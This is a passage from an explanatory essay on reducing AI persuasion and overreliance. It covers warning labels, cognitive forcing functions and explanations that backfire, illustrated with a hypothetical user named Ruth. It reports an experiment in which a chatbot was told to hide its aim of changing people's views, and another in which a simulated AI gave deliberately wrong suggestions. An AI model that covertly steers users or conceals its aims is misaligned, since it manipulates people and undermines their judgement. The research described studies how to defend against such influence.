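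It is less clear whether the warning improved anyone's judgement. The experiment measured how far people's views shifted, and a warning that makes them discount bad arguments may make them discount good ones too. Participants also learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, which would make many people suspicious. An assistant that openly said "I think you should take this job, and here is why" would have no hidden aim to reveal, so a warning might reduce its influence less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all the parts of the warning together, so they can't say which part mattered, and they caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

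A warning would help Ruth most against deference and against arguments she hadn't examined. It might not help when she is tired, because she could know that the assistant was trying to change her mind and still type "you're right" to make it stop.

### Making acceptance slower

Some designs try to make people think before they accept what an AI suggests. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment with 200 online workers in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are small obstacles such as a checklist or a timer that prevents a quick answer. When a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people did better with the obstacles than with explanations of the AI's advice.

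Adding explanations can backfire as a remedy. A 2021 study by researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

But participants disliked the obstacles, and those already inclined to think hard benefited most. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate such friction, but consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, even if the effort would improve their decisions. Buçinca's group has also built a system that estimates how much a user will rely on the AI and intervenes more when that estimate is high.

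If someone like Ruth has to complete a checklist before the assistant will stop arguing, she will probably tick every box and go to bed. The assistant should let her end the conversation with a single click and instead add a delay before the letter is sent.
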